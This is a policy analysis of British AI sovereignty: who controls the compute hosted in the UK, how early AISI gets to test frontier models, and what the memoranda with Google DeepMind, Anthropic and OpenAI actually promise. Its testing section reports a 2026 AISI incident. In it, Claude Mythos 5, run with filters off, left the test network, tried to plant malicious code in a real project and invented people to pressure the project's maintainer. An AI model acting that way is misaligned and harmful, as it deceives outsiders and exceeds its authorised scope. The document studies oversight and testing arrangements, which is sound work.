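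The difference between the first two counts may largely explain why Britain has sovereign control over so little of the AI compute it hosts. Isambard-AI does well on both because a British university owns it, but its chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia could not easily take the chips back, though Britain would depend on the company for spare parts and the next machine.

Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in September 2025, the same month it promised to invest £5 billion in Britain. Google owns the site and runs the cloud service there, and the chips come from an American supplier, whether they are TPUs or Nvidia's. The building could keep British users connected if an undersea cable failed, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that local data centres can make the supply of compute more secure, though they use electricity, water and land. It would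 not help much in a dispute with Google. The company's engineers can presumably stop the service from California, and officials who took over the building would have the machines without the passwords or software to run them.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out AI data centres. The sites and the operator would be British, the chips American, and OpenAI the main customer. This arrangement sounds better for Britain than the one at Waltham Cross, because a British operator could in principle rent the machines to someone else if OpenAI left. But the project has had an unconvincing start. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited one of the key sites before the announcement.

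Another Nscale project, at Loughton in Essex, shows how much a big private machine could add. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips there, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, so at 40% utilisation the site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about eight months. A machine that size would have been useful to the fifty researchers, but Microsoft was to be the main tenant and would presumably have used most of it for its own customers.

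DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. In theory a British user could now take the site, but the local grid cannot supply enough electricity. The connection may not come until the 2030s, when 23,040 of today's chips will seem a very modest amount of computing power. The withdrawal also came at a bad time for Nscale, which was preparing a $3 billion share sale, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). A British operator that relies on one or two American tenants to finance its buildings is less independent than its nationality suggests.

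Some technology companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data, and sometimes the model, inside the customer's country. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI surveyed such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. It found that these services give customers more control over where models run and who handles the data, but often change how customers depend on the supplier without ending that dependence.

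### Whether better methods can make up for missing chips

The last two columns of the table above give a serious reason to doubt the whole argument. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated operations. Isambard-AI could have trained Kimi K2.5 in a month. The comparison with Grok 4 may overstate Kimi K2.5's efficiency, because xAI seems to have got less out of its compute than other companies did. But Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the operations. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

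If that continues, a country with good researchers and modest computing power can domestically train a model that matches last year's frontier, without anyone's permission. London has an unusually large number of people who could do this. Such a model is good enough for translation, routine programming and summarising documents, and much scientific AI needs even less computing power.

Britain may not be able to repeat what Moonshot did, though. The month on Isambard-AI covers only the final run, not the experiments that came before it. The Decoder also reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling the models of its competitor Anthropic, which means training its own model on their answers. If he is right, part of the compute behind Moonshot's cheap models is in Anthropic's data centres. A British team that did the same would depend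 on American models for its training material, and could lose access to them when it most needed an alternative.

Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. When researchers find a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute, Google can use the same method to train a much stronger model on the machines it already has. This is probably why developers of open models keep reaching the level the leaders were at several months earlier but do not overtake them. Lambert expects them to remain in "perpetual catch-up".

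Isambard-AI's computing power is fixed, but according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Britain would therefore have to buy a machine more than six times as powerful every two years to keep its present place. Newer chips are also improving faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power as a whole, so an older machine falls behind even sooner at running models than at training them.

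## Access for safety testing: what was promised and what was delivered

A shortage of chips matters much less for safety testing. A government tester needs a connection to the model, time, skilled staff and the company's consent. Britain has sought that consent since 2023 from both Google DeepMind and labs headquartered in California, so the testing record allows a fairly direct comparison between the lab on home soil and the others.

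### The promises of 2023

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three labs: Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the speed of progress surprised even the lab heads.

On 12 June 2023 Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This was meant to help the government build better tests and understand what the models could do. Sunak also praised Google for bringing its AI division together in Britain under a British leader, but the pledge had the same wording for all three companies.

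The companies could keep a promise of early or priority access by giving either one. Early access presumably means access before public release. Priority access could mean much less, such as a higher request limit on a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

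The second promise came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in a session on testing, and Britain, as chair, published the outcome. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) says tests of dangerous capabilities should take place "before and after" a model's deployment. It gives governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law.

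That clause is the only part of the 2023 promises in which a lab's location matters. Britain could plausibly treat Gemini as partly its own, since many of the people who develop it work in London, but it could hardly treat Claude or GPT that way. However, the statement also preserves the responsibilities of countries where people only use a model, which gave Britain some standing with the Californian labs too. The clause gave Britain a role, but no British law obliged Google to hand over a model.

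In a speech quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Sunak said that governments and companies would test new models together before release. But the published statement does not commit any company to submitting a model. A UK government press release was closer to the statement, saying that governments had a role in seeing that external testing happened.

The pledge and the statement both leave out the details that a tester would most want to settle. Neither specifies whether AISI should see every version of a lab's models or only the most powerful, how long before launch it should see them, or whether it should get the version customers will use or one without safety filters. Neither attaches any consequence to a refusal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share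 their models and depends on their goodwill.

### What the testers receive

The most detailed account of an early test is a technical report by US AISI (later renamed CAISI) and UK AISI (2024). It covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes ran separate tests and compared their methods and results.

Anthropic gave the testers access to the model for a limited period before its release. They first ran trials on a small set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the instructions and software, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed and wrote up the results.

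In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in several steps. The institutes' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent the record back to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of time.

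The commands ran on the testers' side, and only text passed between the testers and the model. This kind of test doesn't require the weights, which normally stay with the company. The testers do need some technical information, such as the format for giving the model its tools. They also need the company to keep the connection open, because the test stops if it closes.

The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American institute tested biology with a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings, so the public record omits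 some of what Britain learned.

The length of access matters because a single failed attempt says little about what a model can do. The two institutes count some tasks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in N attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A later test shows how much the time allowed for testing matters. In May 2026 AISI reported results for a new version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The model had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had previously broken into completely, and succeeded in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the true success rate was 30%, a tester with time for only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the capability.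 With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 3%.

Testers also need enough different tasks. The two institutes measure their uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model passes half of 40 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and cutting it to 4 would take 160 tasks. A company that gives AISI three days with a model may keep its promise of early access, but AISI will learn much less than it would in three weeks.

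The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. They had no veto, and they wrote that their results should not count as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They tested a pre-release version, which a company can still change before launch.

### Testing Claude Mythos 5 without its filters

Companies usually put filters on their most capable models to block dangerous requests. A tester whose request is blocked learns that the filter works, but not what the model could do without it. Those unfiltered capabilities matter if someone might steal the weights or get round the filter. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on a test in July 2026, AISI can turn off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner".

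The test compared two simulated networks, an existing one and a new one. AISI had seven models try to break into them in 122 runs, including 43 by Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI turned off the companies' cyber filters and gave the models open internet access so that they would have roughly the same resources as a human attacker.

In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the simulated network and took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of its total, and the tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of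 lasting harm, but admitted that it had kept internet access open for too long as the models became more capable.

This test matters for Britain's access because two labs headquartered in California let AISI, a British government body, use some of their most dangerous models with the cyber protections off. Anthropic also supplies one of these models, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. But AISI describes the configurations it tested as commercially unavailable, so ordinary British customers could not have bought them.

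The test is evidence of how deep AISI's access went, but not of how early it began, because the July runs came after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 in June. AISI did not name the other five models in its summary, so it is unclear from the summary whether Google gave AISI a version of Gemini on similar terms.

Anthropic also benefited from the test, because it learned from an outside tester that its model may deceive strangers in order to finish a task. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. On the same day, Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the incident may make some companies more cautious about giving AISI access to a model without filters.

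### The first two years of testing

Google DeepMind seems to have been the first lab to keep the promise. In April 2024 Politico reported that DeepMind was the only major lab to have given AISI access to a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 the month before without giving AISI time to test it. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the story, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others at the labs worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed launches.

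A participant in an online discussion wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the story very wrong. They reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early, and that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more. This account is second-hand and anonymous, though the writer evidently knew people in the field.

AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, is consistent with either account. It says, without naming the lab, that AISI had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Politico was probably right about Claude 3, since Clark did not dispute the claim and described early testing as still to be arranged. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had begun to share anything. By October 2024, AISI said it had conducted several tests before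 release.

The Californian labs had caught up by the end of the year. After the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI and US AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published their evaluation in December 2024. The business magazine Raconteur later noted that these were the only two models for which UK AISI had published performance tests. Neither came from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

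### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card at the time. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

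Google said it had not yet published a card because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for its full launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page version, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

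At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google, accusing it of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Companies that signed the commitments promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders, including government institutes, had played in testing. PauseAI UK, an activist group, organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford.

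The letter called on Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. The company said in a statement to Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI.

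Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March. The two statements are compatible if Google regarded the model as still in development while the public was using it, so that AISI saw it before the finished product came out. But early access is supposed to let the government find dangers before people are exposed to them, and by the time AISI received the model, anyone with a free account could use it.

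It is less clear that Google broke its word to Britain by sharing the model late. The lawmakers had a strong case that Google breached the summit commitments, which concerned reporting, because the model card named no testers and came three weeks late. But those commitments did not promise AISI a model before its release. The pledge of June 2023 did promise early access, but only as one of two options, so it did not settle whether Google had to share the model before release.

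AISI got one of the company's most important models late even though Hassabis was running the lab from London at the time, which weakens the case for a home advantage. Another part of the dispute supports it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies also seemed to have broken their promises, but that his group had concentrated on Google because its presence in London made it the easiest lab for British politicians to pressure.

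That pressure may have had some effect. In November 2025, less than three months after the letter, Google launched Gemini 3, its next major version, and announced that it had given AISI early access. Google may have intended to do this anyway, and it didn't say in the announcement how long AISI had had the model.

### The record up to August 2026

By 2026 AISI was testing models that most people could not use. In April Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its abilities, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. AISI was among the recipients. According to the law firm Wiggin, two British ministers then cited AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it in an open letter to business leaders. The government had used a test of a Californian model to warn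 British companies before the public could buy a comparable one.

Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports AISI's tests of the model on simulated networks. Developers usually publish a card with the model, so AISI had probably finished at least some of this testing before the launch. The table below lists the main cases.

| Lab | Model | Date of release or announcement | AISI's access |
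|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed; Google DeepMind, if Politico was right | Unnamed | Early 2024 or before | Before release |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 | None before release, according to Politico |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Before release |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | After release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Before release |
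| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | While only selected partners had it |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | Tested by mid-May |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Tested in July with filters off |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Tested in July with filters off |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Probably before release |

The entries for GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that AISI had the models, but not whether it received them before release. Anthropic, at least, had probably made early access routine. When it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time that AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. That can't be literally true if Politico was right about Claude 3, but it suggests that AISI evaluated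 every later Anthropic model before release until Mythos 5.1.

### Whether home soil made a difference

The timing of AISI's access is reasonably clear for eight of the models in the table, if Mythos Preview counts as early access and the unnamed model was Google's. On that count, AISI had early access to two of Google DeepMind's three models and four of the five from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows no sign of a home advantage, but eight models are probably too few to reveal one.

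Suppose that location made no difference, and that chance alone decided which six of the eight models AISI received early. The probability that all three of Google's models would be among the six is:

(number of ways to choose 3 from 6) ÷ (number of ways to choose 3 from 8) = 20 ÷ 56 ≈ 36%

So even a perfect record for Google DeepMind would have been weak evidence that hosting helped. The actual result, two out of three, is the most likely one by chance, with a probability of about 54%. The comparison would also change a good deal if one model were reclassified, and the first entry depends on a disputed news story.

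The cases are not a random sample either, because they became public when a company wanted to mention a test, AISI chose to publish one, or a journalist asked. AISI said in October 2024 that it had carried out several early tests, but it published only two such evaluations by name that year. Google did not answer an earlier press question, but later told TIME when AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had not, its statement that AISI had tested the model would have suggested that AISI had early access.

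Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because companies don't want competitors to learn about unreleased models and a detailed account of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker. But the secrecy also makes it hard for Parliament to judge whether the arrangements work. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI in July 2026 and waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. Once models are public, a list of the dates on which AISI received them would reveal few technical secrets and allow a much better comparison of the labs.

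The depth of access is even harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI have let AISI test models without their cyber filters, but no public account describes Google's access in as much detail. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which may give it a closer view of the lab's methods than the testing record suggests. Google may privately give AISI as much access as the other labs do, or more.

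AISI's skill is the main rival explanation for its access, since a company has reason to want a skilled tester to examine its models wherever it is headquartered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with bringing leading technical experts into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect.

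The government's skill at testing can't explain the promises companies made in June 2023, though. According to AISI, the government department responsible for AI had only one AI researcher when the institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that month, so the government could barely have tested anything. The companies may have wanted good relations with the prime minister, or a say in future rules, or they may have been as worried about the technology as they told Sunak they were.

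AISI's technical skill more easily explains the later access. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic were taking part in published early tests by the end of that year. If Politico's story was broadly right, Google DeepMind had cooperated sooner, when AISI had less to offer. That earlier cooperation is the best evidence in the record that hosting helped, but DeepMind's lead lasted less than a year, and the company's internal habits could also explain it.

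Hosting may have helped AISI build its expertise. Two of its early research directors, Geoffrey Irving and Christopher Summerfield, had worked at DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. A large lab nearby gives AISI more experienced people to recruit. If the London headquarters helped in this way, AISI would benefit in its dealings with every lab, and comparing Google with the others would not reveal the effect.

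In May 2024 AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work with American colleagues and partly to recruit there. A host government can evidently get some regular contact with frontier researchers by opening an office in California, but this won't give it a company with thousands of British staff and a reputation to protect in London.

If AISI gets access to models because of its skill, other testers with equal skill would weaken its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already see growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits. A Californian lab has less reason to send its model to London if it can get an equally useful test at home. Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 but gave the model to similar organisations in the United States.

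## What the written agreements between Britain and the labs promise

Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government nineteen months before it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026. It had agreed to continue its research with AISI but did not promise to hand over each new model, so withholding Mythos 5.1 did not breach the memorandum. Google DeepMind made firmer promises in December 2025, though also in a memorandum.

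The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Google LLC. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. Its general terms make it voluntary and not legally binding, and English courts enforce an agreement only if the parties meant it to create legal obligations. It has no clause on ending early, but either side can simply stop. Neither side has to spend money, and Google gains no advantage in bidding for government contracts.

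### What each clause gives Britain

The text contains no dates or quantities apart from the 36 months, so the strength of each promise depends largely on its verb. Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business "will explore" a Gemini product for government departments, and the lab "may offer" help from its engineers. Google will also "seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The company could meet these commitments by holding meetings and working on a curriculum model that schools never received. If the products did appear, they would give Britain ordinary public use, in a version adapted to British offices or schools, and departments would have to buy them under the normal procurement rules.

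The clause on science is firmer. British researchers "will receive priority access" to the lab's latest scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, AlphaEvolve, WeatherNext and AI co-scientist. But the text does not define priority, which could mean a head start of several months, a higher usage limit or a better place in a queue. The department and the company had not settled what the promise covered when they signed it. According to the UK government's press release from the day of publication, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as Google DeepMind backs UK*, they would "now work together to determine priority access".

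Google will also help identify which British datasets most need preparing for use with AI, in fields such as fusion energy. Britain may therefore give access to its data as well as gain access to AI, since well-organised public data are valuable to a company that trains models. However, the clause covers only which datasets to prioritise, and sharing any personal data would require a separate agreement.

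The automated laboratory gives Britain none of the six kinds of access. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, describe a site where Gemini would direct robots to make and examine hundreds of materials a day. They promised to set it up in 2026, but the memorandum does not include that date, and in it the two sides agree only to support the launch of such facilities. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, described the laboratory as an independent project that Google DeepMind pays for in full and the government does not run. Her answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). British scientists may benefit from discoveries made there, but the memorandum gives them no right to use the equipment or see the results.

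Google agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. In 2023 the labs had offered the government "early or priority access". The new agreement omits the word "early", so Google could wait until a model's public release to share it and plausibly claim to have kept its word. The government had good reason to ask for clearer wording, because Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it in March 2025. However, just weeks before the signing, AISI had received Gemini 3 ahead of its release, so Google's practice may be better than its written promise.

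Google and the government will also explore defending British networks with AI tools such as Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown security flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs faulty code. The memorandum has no clause on assured supply, possession of the weights or help building a successor model.

### The separate research agreement with AISI

On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a second memorandum, which covers joint research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) name three research areas and write that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and publish jointly with it.

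One is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning many models produce before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning and catch a plan to deceive or cause harm before the model acts, but only if the reasoning includes what led the model to its answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so researchers may need access that a subscription doesn't provide.

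Another area is what the company calls socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. An example would be a companion chatbot that did everything a lonely person asked but left that person lonelier. The remaining area is economics. To predict how AI will affect jobs over the long term, researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts check and score them, and sort them by features such as complexity.

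The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives a slightly narrower account. It lists chain-of-thought monitoring and economics as the initial areas but omits the work on wellbeing, and it mentions shared data and ideas but not shared models. It may be a shorter summary, but access to proprietary models is the part of the research agreement that would matter most to Britain, and only the company's announcement mentions it.

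The research agreement may also bias AISI's tests of Google's models. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, asked whether AISI could stay objective about a partner. William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, did not answer directly. He said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and concerned future questions more than current models. He also said that no money would change hands and that the results would be public. Those terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but AISI's researchers will still depend on Google's goodwill for material they can't get elsewhere, and a harsh test report could damage that goodwill.

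### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The table compares the later memorandum with two that the UK government signed with Californian labs in 2025, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
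| Public services | Explore AI tools to help people find government information and services | Look for uses across government and business | Explore Gemini for departments; try to adapt it to England's curriculum |
| Science | Explore ways to advance research | Perhaps explore new research infrastructure | Priority access to the latest scientific tools, four of them named |
| AISI | Continue the research collaboration | Perhaps add an information-sharing programme | Priority technical access to frontier models, and information exchange |
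| Infrastructure | Explore how to secure the AI supply chain | Identify ways to deliver the government's plans | Support the launch of automated laboratories |
| Duration | None given | None given | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind, the lab on home soil, promised more in writing than OpenAI or Anthropic. Only Google agreed to give scientists or AISI priority, and only its memorandum has a fixed term. But its London headquarters may not be the reason. The government negotiated this memorandum last, with the experience of the other two behind it. Google DeepMind also had specialised scientific tools to offer, while the other two companies mainly sold general-purpose models. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving AISI early access since 2024 without a priority clause.

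Google's treatment of other countries is a better test, and it shows no advantage for Britain. In the month it signed the British memorandum, Google also committed to the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme for AI in science. It then opened an early access scheme for its scientific tools to all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) describes a further $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. The American package includes AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, all named in the British text, and a year of Gemini for tens of thousands of laboratory staff. The British memorandum contains no comparable sum or number of users.

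Google also seems to want similar agreements elsewhere, since Hassabis and colleagues call the British partnership a "blueprint for other countries". Anthropic already has one, a memorandum on AI opportunities that it signed with the Australian Government (2026) in April.

### What had arrived by December 2026

British scientists received some useful tools in the first year, but on much the same terms as everyone else. In September 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a set of predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in human DNA. Any academic can use it for free, and companies will be able to get it through Google's cloud business. Gareth Hawkes of Exeter University tried it on the genomes of more than 54,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health database, and found 22% more associations in the parts of the genome that don't code for proteins (Constantin,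 2026, *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*). A team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also used the predictions to find a variant in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. If the release involved any early access, British and American researchers both had it.

Google offered its other tools widely too. In 2026, Kohli and Matias's *Gemini for Science* announced prototypes based on AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve, with access opening gradually to people who register an interest. In October the company offered 200 European scientists direct access to its scientific tools, including AlphaFold 3, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts the accompanying computing credits at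 $3 million, or about $15,000 per scientist if all 200 places are filled. Any British scientists among them would get the same access as the other European scientists.

Better evidence of early access predates the memorandum. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes how Imperial scientists tested the tool before its launch. Checking a new prediction in the laboratory could have taken years, so they asked it a question they had already answered through unpublished experiments. Being a short journey from the lab's headquarters may have helped Imperial, but Stanford is also among the more than 100 institutions that Kohli and Matias say are helping to check Google's scientific tools. Imperial had a working relationship with the company's researchers but no right to access.

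Ministers have given few details about progress. In February 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that work on many of the commitments was still in its early phases (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026). The next month an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with any of the three labs. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named none. He gave two examples of work under way, an Anthropic assistant for the government's website and an OpenAI project with the Ministry of Justice (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither involved Google DeepMind. In January, when another MP asked whether other labs had given AISI the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3, Narayan refused to give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament).

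The laboratory does not appear to have opened. In March Narayan still expected it to open during 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). That spring Google DeepMind was advertising for staff to help establish what it now called the Materials Discovery Laboratory. No opening had been reported by early December.

The results from public services look better, but they all date from before the signing. Hassabis and colleagues cite three trials:

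- Extract, a government tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data, takes 40 seconds for a document that previously took up to two hours. That is up to 180 times faster, but it measures only the conversion. A council also needs to know how many errors staff must correct and whether planning decisions come sooner.
- Teachers in a pilot in Northern Ireland saved an average of 10 hours a week by using Gemini for administration and lesson ideas. A photo caption in the same announcement gives the saving as "up to 10 hours", which is a much weaker result.
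- In a randomised trial by Eedi, an education company, pupils who had short AI tutoring sessions under a teacher's supervision were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than pupils who had only human tutors. This is the strongest evidence of the three because chance decided who got the AI, though the company calls the trial exploratory.

These trials show that Gemini can be useful in a British council or school, but not that the memorandum or the lab's headquarters brought Britain anything extra.

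OpenAI and Anthropic made the largest offer of model access with a published value. In October 2026 the government announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. Koopman (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models, while Google DeepMind "will support" the project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the total of public funding and company commitments at up to £300 million. The government's share and the credits account for all of that, so the total apparently includes no amount for Google's support.

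Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the £200 million is in credits, not cash. Credits are prepaid use of a company's own models. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and they encourage researchers to build their work around its products. But they are more definite than a promise of priority, because scientists can count and spend them.

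### The case for and against such agreements

The main attraction of a memorandum is speed. The government signed with all three labs in ten months without a new law or a budget. Companies may also promise more when they can't be sued for falling short. Google's lawyers would probably have removed "priority access" from a contract or defined it so narrowly that it meant little. The government also benefits from not being legally bound. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out that the OpenAI text leaves ministers free to accept a deal from Anthropic.

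A memorandum can also start a working relationship that leads to a firmer agreement. The department later chose Anthropic to help build the website assistant, which will begin by helping people find work and training, and the company presents the project as a continuation of its 2025 memorandum. The department's ties with Google DeepMind are unusually close. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research there, is also one of the department's AI ambassadors and chaired the panel assessing bids for a public research laboratory worth up to £40 million, according to the UK government. Such roles are easier to fill when the company's researchers live in London.

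But Britain has no legal remedy if a company breaks its promise. If American laboratories received the next version of AlphaGenome six months before British ones, a minister could complain to Google, but no court could order the company to act or to compensate the scientists. A breach would also be hard to prove while "priority" is undefined. Goodwill depends on particular people too, and within eight months of the signing Hassabis was no longer running the lab.

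Critics also worry about dependence. DESIblitz reports that they called an earlier agreement with Google, from July 2025, "dangerously naive", warning that it could make public services too reliant on private companies and leave politicians less able to regulate them. Engadget similarly argues that officials who rely on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions.

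The memoranda don't tie Britain to one supplier, and having several gives it some protection. Dependence arises later, when an individual service is built on one company's model. Extract needs Gemini, so if Google withdrew the model, councils would have to find a replacement or go back to manual typing. The government is funding some alternatives, including the SOFAIR Lab at University College London. According to UKRI, the public research funding agency, the lab aims to produce open-source models, partly to reduce dependence on a few providers.

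### What a binding version would contain

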